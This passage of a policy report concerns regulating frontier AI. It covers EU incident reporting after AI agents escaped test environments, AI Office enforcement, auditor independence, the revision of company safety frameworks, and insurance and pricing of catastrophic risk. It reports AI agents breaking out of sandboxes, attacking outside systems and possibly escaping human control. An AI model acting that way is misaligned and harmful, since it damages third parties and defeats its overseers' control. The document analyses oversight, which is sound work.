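A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* takes a middle position. The official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico notes that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

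In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In this case, one of the two OpenAI models was already on the market, and the official accepted that the breach had affected the EU. But if an unreleased model broke into an American medical supplier with no European customers, and engineers shut it down within an hour, the Act would not apply on the Commission's reading, and on the critics' reading it might not apply even if the supplier were in Paris.

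A regulator could learn from each of these cases that a test environment failed to contain a model. A law meant to help regulators learn from such failures should therefore require a report whenever a model escapes its test environment. The victim's location and the model's release date should matter only for deciding who has jurisdiction over penalties. Under the present rules, a developer's lawyers have to settle several difficult questions before they know whether a report is due, and a company that doesn't want to report can usually find an argument against it.

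### The AI Office's first enforcement steps

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers about the security of their models, their use of independent evaluators and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

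A company that ignores one of these requests, or gives a false or incomplete answer, risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

By October 9, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, met the AI Office's scientific panel and also listed incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators.

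On November 6 the office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the office asked because the incident reports companies were filing did not give the Commission an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

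Her account suggests that companies failing to notice incidents is at least as large a problem as companies failing to report them. The threat of a fine for a misleading answer gives companies a reason to be truthful about what they know, but it doesn't help much with an unnoticed incident in one of 141,000 records unless the office also asks how the company searched. The August questions about monitoring may therefore be more useful than the November questions about numbers.

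Both companies replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. These sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would partly avoid the argument over whether each one was reportable. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on December 6.

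The office has few people for this work. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

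It also has sources besides the developers. Employees and contractors can anonymously send tips through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on another company's model can file complaints about its developer. The public has a complaints form too, but Help Net Security notes that it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A person whose website an agent had damaged could not use that form to report a breach of those duties.

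### Who chooses and pays the auditors

An auditor's report may be no more reliable than the company's own account. AI evaluation today has much in common with auditing in Gujarat before the trial. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate confidential contracts that often restrict what the evaluator can publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators need the developer's cooperation to get access to its next model, which may lead them to soften their criticism. Evaluators of frontier models also have only a handful of possible clients, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who lost one could look for work at hundreds of other plants.

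The small number of developers also makes it hard to apply ordinary safeguards for auditor independence. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. An AI auditor whose only income was equal fees from five frontier developers would get 20% from each, so every client would exceed the threshold. Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

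Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that firms disclose their financial ties, and that staff wait before moving between auditor and developer. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. These measures are sensible, but Gujarat's recertification, limits on repeat work and threat of losing a licence did not prevent widespread false reporting while the plants still hired their own auditors.

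Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem. They would forbid payment that depends on an audit's findings, but say this is not enough if an auditor expects a favourable report to bring more work. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or businesses that use the models could pay auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on these alternatives by the end of 2026, but did not recommend any one of them because the evidence was so limited. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or would gain from more auditing, so their warning that the present arrangement could produce rubber-stamping deserves some weight.

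Any state audit requirement, including one in Illinois, will recreate Gujarat's old audit market if developers hire and pay the auditors. The voluntary accord with the White House lets companies choose their own auditors. California's expert panel suggested that the state might assign them, which would adopt the first of the four changes in the Gujarat trial but could achieve little without the other three. Duflo and colleagues point out that random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the work, and that higher pay might just become side payments if nobody checks the results.

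Pollution auditors in Gujarat could take samples directly from the chimney or the drain, but AI auditors often depend on logs and documents that the developer provides. An honest auditor can therefore repeat a developer's false account without knowing it. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They say that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, an audit report should state which evidence the auditors collected themselves and which they received from the developer.

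### What a trial of AI auditors would look like

There are too few frontier developers for a comparable trial to assign half of them to each group, but it could randomise individual audits instead. Each audit would check one claim about one company, for example that a test environment has no internet connection. That kind of claim proved false in Anthropic's tests.

For half of the audits, the developer would hire an auditor in the usual way. For the rest, the regulator would pick an auditor at random from an accredited pool, pay a fixed fee from an industry levy and reward accuracy. A second team would repeat one in five of these audits without warning during the trial. At the end, independent teams would recheck every claim in both groups and count how many the original auditors had wrongly approved.

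About 80 audits would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Gujarat, where false approvals fell from 29% to 6%. If the effect were half as large, the trial would need more than 400. Audits of the same company tend to resemble one another, which would raise both numbers. A regulator could probably manage 80 audits over two years, but 400 would strain the existing supply of auditors.

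The second team's findings would be harder to interpret than a repeat reading from a chimney, because two competent AI auditors might disagree when the evidence is ambiguous or when the developer has updated its model between their visits. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that would help, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. In an AI audit, a few trusted staff at the developer could plant ten harmless records of fake incidents in the logs. An auditor who found nine would be more reliable than one who found two.

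The same method could test the developer. Suppose a regulator arranged ten simulated incidents over a year and only a few people at the company knew about them. If the monitoring team noticed seven and the company reported four of those, the company would have noticed 70% of the incidents and reported 57% of the ones it noticed. The regulator would then know whether to demand better monitoring or to investigate the managers who decide what to report.

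Developers could still undermine the trial by giving assigned auditors less access than they gave the ones they hired. Gujarat's plants risked closure if they didn't file an audit, and some still didn't. An AI regulator would need a similar penalty, or at least a rule that treats an unjustified refusal of access as a failed audit. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds evidence without good reason.

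## Are targets tightened in time?

Accurate reports do little to protect people if the limits legislators first set never change. Three schemes outside AI have run long enough that we can compare what officials learned with what they then changed.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. Under its modest first target, richer countries would halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, by the end of the 1990s. Just over five years after signing, governments had agreed that these countries would stop using CFCs almost entirely by 1996.

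| Meeting | CFCs in richer countries | Other substances |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve by 1998–99 | Freeze halons, used in fire extinguishers, from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End halons by 2000; add two solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End halons by 1994; add HCFCs (replacements for CFCs) and methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Montreal, 1997 | No change | End methyl bromide by 2005, five years sooner than planned |
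| Montreal, 2007 | No change | End HCFCs ten years sooner than planned |
| Kigali, 2016 | No change | Add HFCs, a later generation of replacements, and cut them by 85% by 2036 |

At least every four years, panels of scientists, engineers and economists report on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes work. The ozone treaty's members meet every year and can tighten the limit on any substance the treaty already covers. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The new limit binds every member about six months later, even those that voted against it, and needs no new ratification. The members have always agreed by consensus, but a country tempted to hold out knows it could be outvoted. Adding a new substance is slower, because each country has to ratify the amendment.

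The treaty had other advantages. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Substitutes existed or were nearly ready, and DuPont could hope to sell them. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and since 1991 a fund that richer countries pay for has covered the added cost of switching.

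### The Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own climate pledge. Every five years, each member submits a new pledge, which is supposed to go further than the last. A committee can ask why a pledge is missing, but nobody can reject a weak pledge or fine a country for failing to meet its pledge. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for the latest pledges.

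The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these pledges each year with the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if every country fully carries out its pledge, and 2.8°C under current policies. The projection for full pledges was 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. But 0.1°C of that improvement came from a change in UNEP's methods, and the withdrawal of the United States will cancel another 0.1°C, so the new pledges achieved very little. UNEP calculates that the world would have to cut annual emissions by 55% between 2019 and 2035 to follow a path to 1.5°C, but emissions rose by 2.3% in 2024.

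The agreement's defenders can point out that projected warming has fallen since governments adopted it. Dawn reports that the world was then on course for about 4°C. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of the fall, and nobody knows how much the agreement contributed to their spread.

### US air quality standards

The EPA has usually missed its five-year legal deadline for reviewing air quality limits. The first deadline was the end of 1980. Between then and 2025, the agency completed 13 reviews of its health limits for particles, ozone and lead. Only two came within five years of the previous decision.

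Lead was the worst case. The EPA set a limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1978 and left it there for 30 years, although research linked much lower exposures to harm in children. In 2004 campaigners in Missouri, home to a large lead smelter, sued over the missed reviews. A court set a deadline, and in 2008 the agency cut the limit by 90%.

When the EPA does finish a review, it often tightens the limit. It cut the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024, although the next administration asked a court to strike down the second cut. But a punctual review doesn't guarantee a stricter limit. In 2020 the agency reviewed its limits for both particles and ozone and left them unchanged.

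### What separates success from delay

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert findings go to a meeting that can change every country's obligations within months. The EPA also gets thorough scientific advice, but it faces no penalty for missing its deadlines unless somebody sues. The Paris Agreement sets deadlines for new pledges, which most countries eventually submit, but each government decides how ambitious its own pledge should be.

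Three cases can't establish that binding adjustments made the difference. The Montreal Protocol's members may have moved faster because there were few producers, substitutes were affordable, the treaty included trade restrictions and a fund, or the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica was frightening. Some combination of these might also explain it.

Comparisons within the treaty offer a little evidence that a good procedure can speed up a change when an industry has an alternative, but may achieve much less without one. Methyl bromide went through the same procedure as CFCs, but farmers had no equally good replacement for some crops. American strawberry growers were still receiving exemptions in 2016, 11 years after the pesticide was supposed to be phased out. HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer, had substitutes and few producers. Governments agreed to binding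 cuts in them in 2016, less than a year after leaving carbon dioxide, which comes from nearly every part of the economy, to voluntary pledges.

### How three companies rewrote their safety frameworks

In AI, companies have revised their own targets far more often than governments have revised theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary safety framework that ties commitments to capabilities. In the first versions, all three companies promised tests at fixed intervals, and most also promised a halt if safeguards were not ready. The table compares the first versions with later ones. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for better methods.

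| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First version** | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| **Later version compared** | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| **Testing at first** | Every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubled | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
| **Testing later** | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | Before any release that might reach a threshold | Before a new model's first outside release, then after major gains |
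| **Halt at first** | No training or release without adequate safeguards | No further development if risk stayed "critical" despite safeguards | Hold development or release, or add other precautions |
| **Halt later** | Promised only in certain competitive situations | At "Critical", until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Outside release waits until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |

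Some commitments became stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires public risk reports, and the trust that elects most of the company's board can demand an outside review of them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an earlier warning level for some dangers, calls for stronger security against insiders and covers harmful manipulation, which the first version left out. OpenAI lowered its threshold for critical cyberattack capability. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", but under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), doing so in many well-protected critical systems is enough.

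Other targets became looser. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks and made the critical level for AI research harder to reach. Under the 2023 version, a model reached that level if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the compute needed for a result. Now it must outperform human research scientists, or speed up progress fivefold for several months. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it activated that standard for the first time.

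OpenAI's old rule against releasing models above "medium" risk applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a highly capable model if it judged the safeguards good enough. The change was therefore smaller than it looked when Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models.

The most common change was to vaguer wording. All three companies replaced at least some numerical triggers for testing with their own judgment. Anthropic says that fixed tests went out of date and that detailed lists of future safeguards proved too rigid. These are fair reasons, but vaguer wording makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, considers the updated framework an improvement overall but finds its new level for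 models that might escape human control notably vague. The review also notes that the framework doesn't specify who can block a release.

A company can extend a deadline of its own that it finds inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed and lower-quality testing (Anthropic, 2026). The explanation is plausible, and the company disclosed the lapse itself. But the EPA could not have extended its deadline on lead to 30 years in the same way.

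### If a rival goes ahead

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The most important revision, made that month, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead, and the promise lasts only as long as the lead. The other is when every close competitor can make a strong case that its own models are safe, and Anthropic must then match them. Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in that case but doesn't have to.

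OpenAI's clause is narrower. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, that it announces the change and that it stays more protective than the other developer. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and the other developer's stopped 60%, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 61%. The other developer's safeguards would then determine OpenAI's minimum, unless the other conditions required more. Google DeepMind has no separate clause, but it counts the weak safeguards of similar public models as a reason to think its own release adds little risk.

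Anthropic's defence is that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their influence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such limits is better than retaining promises a company won't keep. That is probably right for one company. It is also a good argument for rules that bind all companies at once, as a Montreal Protocol adjustment binds all countries. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide whether developers' safety cases are good enough.

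### Legal thresholds and the pace of releases

Governments, by contrast, have not changed any of the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act or the US state laws since adopting them. The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 floating-point operations since the Act took effect in August 2024, while frontier training compute has grown roughly 40-fold, according to Epoch AI's central estimate.

Regulators can change a threshold more easily before anyone has duties under it. In April 2025, the European Commission's draft guidelines treated models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP as general-purpose. By July, the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP.

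A fixed number is a bigger problem when the technology changes quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about 75 days later. At that rate, one company would release about five flagship models between annual reviews and 24 between reviews on the EPA's five-year schedule. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. Companies can revise their policies fast enough to keep up with their own products when they want to, but they also decide whether the revisions make those policies stricter or looser.

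### Whether triggers work faster

Advocates of triggers reply that a response can begin the day a model reaches a dangerous level, regardless of the review date. OpenAI tested this in August 2026, when Astra approached the critical level for cyberattacks.

- **August 7:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.
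- **August 18:** The company disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned run was still on hold.
- **August 28:** It restarted a large training run that it had paused.
- **September 1:** It confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **September 3:** It released the model.

The trigger was fast. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring added in response used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

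However, the company didn't simply carry out an existing plan. Its 2025 framework said it would halt further development of a model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this update was still under way. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes pausing only the activities that fell short of the new controls, so some work on Astra continued.

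OpenAI could answer that it specified the new controls as soon as it raised the alarm, which would have ended the halt almost immediately, and the wording may allow that. But it means that the company wrote much of the standard when the model was already near the threshold, and then decided for itself that it had met that standard.

The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but hard to judge. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Other safeguards would catch some of the requests that Astra failed to refuse. But nobody outside OpenAI could check whether 91.5% was enough, because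 the company's Preparedness Framework set no required figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already criticised the framework's sections on safeguards for saying almost nothing about how sure the company had to be that they worked.

The threshold can't account for the whole slowdown, because OpenAI had paused some training over the Hugging Face breach before it raised the alarm about Astra. A company with the same test results but no recent breach might have done less.

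It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. As a sensible precaution, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

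In July Anthropic clarified that AI assistance does not meet the threshold if overall progress is no faster than before, even if progress would have been much slower without it. METR's finding in November that AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models would therefore not settle whether the company had crossed the threshold, and a trigger can be delayed for as long as that is disputed.

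A legal trigger could keep the speed and remove some of these weaknesses. The law would have to require developers to publish the necessary safeguards, with figures, well before a model came near the threshold. Someone outside the company would decide when the developer had met them, and if it was unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold, it would be treated as having crossed. OpenAI set a good precedent for that last rule when it decided to act because it could not rule out critical capabilities.

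### Climate policy as a guide and as a warning

Some people think AI regulators should learn from climate policy because it is the longest attempt to manage a danger whose worst effects arrive years after the decisions that cause them. The harm also falls largely on people who had no say, and waiting makes change harder because companies keep building on the old technology. Supporters of the comparison can cite common rules for reporting emissions, the drop in projected warming since 2015, and the EU's carbon market, whose cap falls each year without a new vote. Christoph's proposal for compute permits draws on climate policy in this way.

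Others see climate negotiations as a warning, because three decades of them have produced a great deal of reporting, but global emissions were still rising in 2024. In their view, a process that takes five years to produce a slightly better pledge would be far too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

The companies' frameworks are strong evidence for the second group's view, because they closely resemble Paris pledges. Each company sets, publishes and revises its own target, and faces no penalty for breaking it unless a law imposes one. Under the Paris Agreement, countries are at least expected to make each new pledge go further than the last. Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" weakening its goals simply because it can't reach them.

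California's SB 53 improves on this by requiring large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, review it every year and explain any major change within 30 days, but it does not stop them from weakening the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for their legal duties, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the state may not be able to enforce promises in their voluntary frameworks.

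The first group is right that the structure of the AI industry is more promising than this record suggests. A handful of companies train frontier models, much as a handful made CFCs, so regulators would have far fewer firms to persuade than they do with fossil fuels. But a substitute may be harder to find. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas kept their food cold, whereas AI companies' customers want more capable models, and the capabilities that help a software engineer also help an attacker.

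Some dangerous practices do have substitutes, though. A developer can test agents in a sealed environment instead of one connected to the internet, or leave certain biology texts out of the training data, and still sell a very capable model. Regulators could probably tighten limits on those practices quickly, as governments did with CFCs. A limit on capability itself would be more like a limit on carbon dioxide, because it would restrict what customers are paying for.

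## Can prices and premiums reflect rare catastrophes?

A price on risk could give developers a reason to be safer even when officials are slow to tighten a limit. But somebody has to work out the price, and the best-known successes of pricing are a poor guide to a disaster that has never happened, because they concern pollutants that power stations emit continuously.

### Markets for pollution that regulators can count

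In 1990 the US Congress capped power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain. The scheme began in 1995 with the 110 dirtiest plants and covered nearly all large fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Its final cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980. A plant needed one permit for each ton. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and a plant without enough permits paid an automatic fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and had to make up the shortfall from the following year's permits. Permits usually cost a few hundred dollars or less, so cheating made little sense, and compliance was close to perfect.

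Emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while generation from coal rose by 25%. Trading explains only part of the fall, because cheaper rail transport had already made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming attractive. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018) estimated that trading saved a little over $200 million in 2002, compared with a rule that set the same emission rate for every plant. They also found that trading shifted emissions towards the more crowded eastern states, which added over $2 billion in health damage that year, though the cap's total health benefits were far larger. Christoph's risk multiplier is meant to avoid a similar problem with AI permits.

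The EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, started with too many permits. Governments handed them out free, based largely on companies' own forecasts, and the companies had good reason to forecast high. The first verified figures, published in April 2006, showed that emissions were below the number of permits. The price roughly halved within days and was near zero by the end of 2007. It collapsed again after the 2008 recession, when factories needed fewer permits and companies could use more than a billion credits from projects abroad. By 2013 a permit cost about €5.

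Officials repaired the market in stages. They postponed the sale of 900 million permits, made the cap fall faster, and in 2019 set up a reserve that automatically holds back permits when the surplus is too large. The price briefly reached €100 in 2023. A regulator issuing AI permits would also depend on companies' forecasts of their own training, so it would need a similar reserve from the start.

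By 2024, emissions covered by the EU carbon market were about 50% below their 2005 level. Most of that fall would probably have happened without the market, since renewable power became cheaper and some industries shrank. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and markets. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. The EU market's effect was about 7%. If emissions fell from 100 to 50 and the market lowered them by 7%, they would have fallen to about 54 without it. Many of the evaluations cover years when carbon prices were low, so the effect today may be larger.

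Carbon offsets have a much worse record. An offset is a credit for emissions that a project claims to have prevented, for example by protecting a forest. Probst and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of projects whose credits represented almost a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and estimated that less than 16% of those tonnes were real reductions. They found no significant reduction from wind farms or changes in forest management. Many of the wind farms would have been built without the credits.

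The price of a catastrophe has to rest on a guess about what would have happened, as a carbon offset does, rather than on a measurement like a chimney monitor's record of emissions. Both the buyer and the seller of an offset gain if the guess about what would have been emitted is too high. A developer that claimed a discount for preventing a disaster would be asking the regulator to accept an estimate of how likely the disaster had been.

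### When a limit works better than a price

Even if regulators could measure harm perfectly, they would rarely know what it will cost firms to reduce it. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 how this uncertainty affects the choice between putting a price on harm and setting a limit on it. Suppose the regulator sets either one at the level where the expected cost of the last unit of reduction equals its benefit. If reductions turn out to be expensive, firms under a limit must make them anyway. A price lets firms reduce harm less when reductions are expensive and more when they are cheap, which saves money but no longer fixes the amount of harm.

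Weitzman's formula weighs the saving against the extra harm:

advantage of a price = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of marginal cost, which measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of one more unit of reduction. C″ is how steeply that cost rises as firms reduce more. The slope of marginal benefit, B″, is negative because each further reduction prevents less harm than the one before. The formula favours a price if the result is positive and a limit if it is negative.

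Suppose σ² and C″ both equal 1, and marginal cost turns out to be 1 higher than expected. Under a price, firms reduce by one unit less, which saves 0.5 more than the regulator expected that unit to be worth. If B″ is −0.5, forgoing the unit does 0.25 more harm than expected, so the price is better by 0.25. If B″ is −4, the extra harm is 2, and the price is worse by 1.5. The results are the same if marginal cost turns out to be 1 lower.

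For AI, this suggests that a limit is better than a price near any point where damage rises steeply, such as the level of capability at which a model could escape human control. Under a tax, a developer that found training more profitable than expected would pay and go past that point. Well below it, where more training adds only a little ordinary harm, a price might work better.

But the regulator has to know roughly where that point is. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster will occur once a developer's training passes some threshold between 0 and 100 units, with every level equally likely. Each unit then adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, or $10 billion in expected damage. The expected benefit of holding back one more unit is constant, so B″ is zero and the formula favours a price. If better evaluations showed that the threshold lay between 60 and 65 units, each unit in that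 range would add $200 billion in expected damage and the units below 60 would add none. A limit at 60 would then be the obvious choice. Better measurement would make a price easier to set, but it can also strengthen the case for a limit.

A regulator may also refuse to rely on averages when the loss is irreversible. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) studies a regulator who knows the average harm from each unit of an activity but not which users cause it. The regulator can choose any schedule of charges, including a tax rate that rises with use, and picks the policy with the best result in the worst case. That policy is a simple ceiling on use, unless the regulator knows that the people or firms keenest on the activity tend to do less harm per unit. In that case, a flat tax equal to the average harm is best.

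Suppose ten developers cause an average of $10 million of harm per unit of training. If one developer causes all of it, its harm is $100 million per unit, and a tax of $10 million per unit covers only a tenth of that. If that developer trains 30 units, it does $3 billion of damage and pays $300 million. A cap of 12 units per developer would limit the damage to $1.2 billion, whichever developer was dangerous.

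Kang also applies this approach to Weitzman's problem, assuming a constant marginal benefit. Under Weitzman's formula, a price is always better in that case, but Kang's cautious regulator still chooses a limit because reductions may be most expensive when they are most needed. This could easily happen with AI, since a breakthrough that makes a model far more useful may also make it far more dangerous. Its developer would then be most willing to pay the tax when it ought to stop.

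The result gives advocates of hard limits an argument that does not depend on damage rising steeply. But the regulator in Kang's model needs to know the average harm to set the ceiling, and nobody knows this for an AI catastrophe. Planning only for the worst case also ignores how unlikely it is, so a regulator that did so everywhere would restrict much harmless work.

### How insurers have priced disasters

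Insurers routinely price rare disasters. Trout examines their record in four fields, and nuclear power is the most encouraging. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American reactor operators to carry insurance, settled who was liable for an accident and committed the government to covering losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their money in a single organisation, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Its inspectors visit each reactor, and it charges more for plants with poor engineering. These surcharges correlate with the findings of federal inspectors and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

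In 1981, researchers used nuclear insurance premiums to work out how often insurers expected a reactor core to suffer serious damage. They arrived at about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the first rate would mean about one accident every four years and the second about one every 200. A 1992 review of events at the plants found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

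The insurers' apparent foresight is impressive, but some of it may have been caution, because a premium includes a margin for profit and uncertainty. Their policies also have limits, and the maximum cover has not grown much since 1957 after inflation, so the pool has never had to price the very worst accidents. The surcharges show that insurers could tell safer plants from less safe ones. They do not show that surcharges made any plant safer, because federal inspectors were pressing for improvements at the same time.

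Insurers handled terrorism risk much worse. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, the most expensive event in insurance history at the time. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising their prices, and the premium that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

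Life insurers had models of epidemics and coped fairly well with the COVID-19 pandemic. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some had thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

Trout concludes that insurers price a danger competently if they have recognised it, even with little data, but fail badly when they have not thought of it. These cases are easier to tell apart in hindsight. Terrorist attacks had already cost insurers hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, so insurers knew about terrorism but misjudged how bad it could get. An insurer today could list loss of control or an engineered disease as an AI risk and still underestimate the damage.

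### The argument over cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and scholars disagree about what it shows. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this never happened. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security usually paid the same.

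Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, trace the failure to cyber insurers' lack of information. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and old claims were a poor guide to new ones because attackers changed their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires because a proper technical inspection was expensive and might send the customer to a competitor. But a company could truthfully answer that it used two-step logins even if it had forgotten to turn them on for its older accounts. Even after an attack, insurers often did not learn which defences had been in place, sometimes because the lawyers they supplied kept that information out of the record so that plaintiffs could not use it.

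Trout reads the same history more favourably. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber claims that year were only 32.4% of premiums, a lower share than in earlier years. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic and the sudden shift to remote work. However, Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, and the pandemic can't explain the increase in 2019.

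The two sides disagree less than it seems. Trout's figures show that insurers charged enough in total to stay profitable, and Trout accepts that this shows little about whether they priced each customer accurately. Insurers can stay in business without accurate individual pricing, but their customers then have no financial reason to be safer. Individual pricing matters most for regulation, and on that question the cyber insurance record supports Schwarcz and Wolff.

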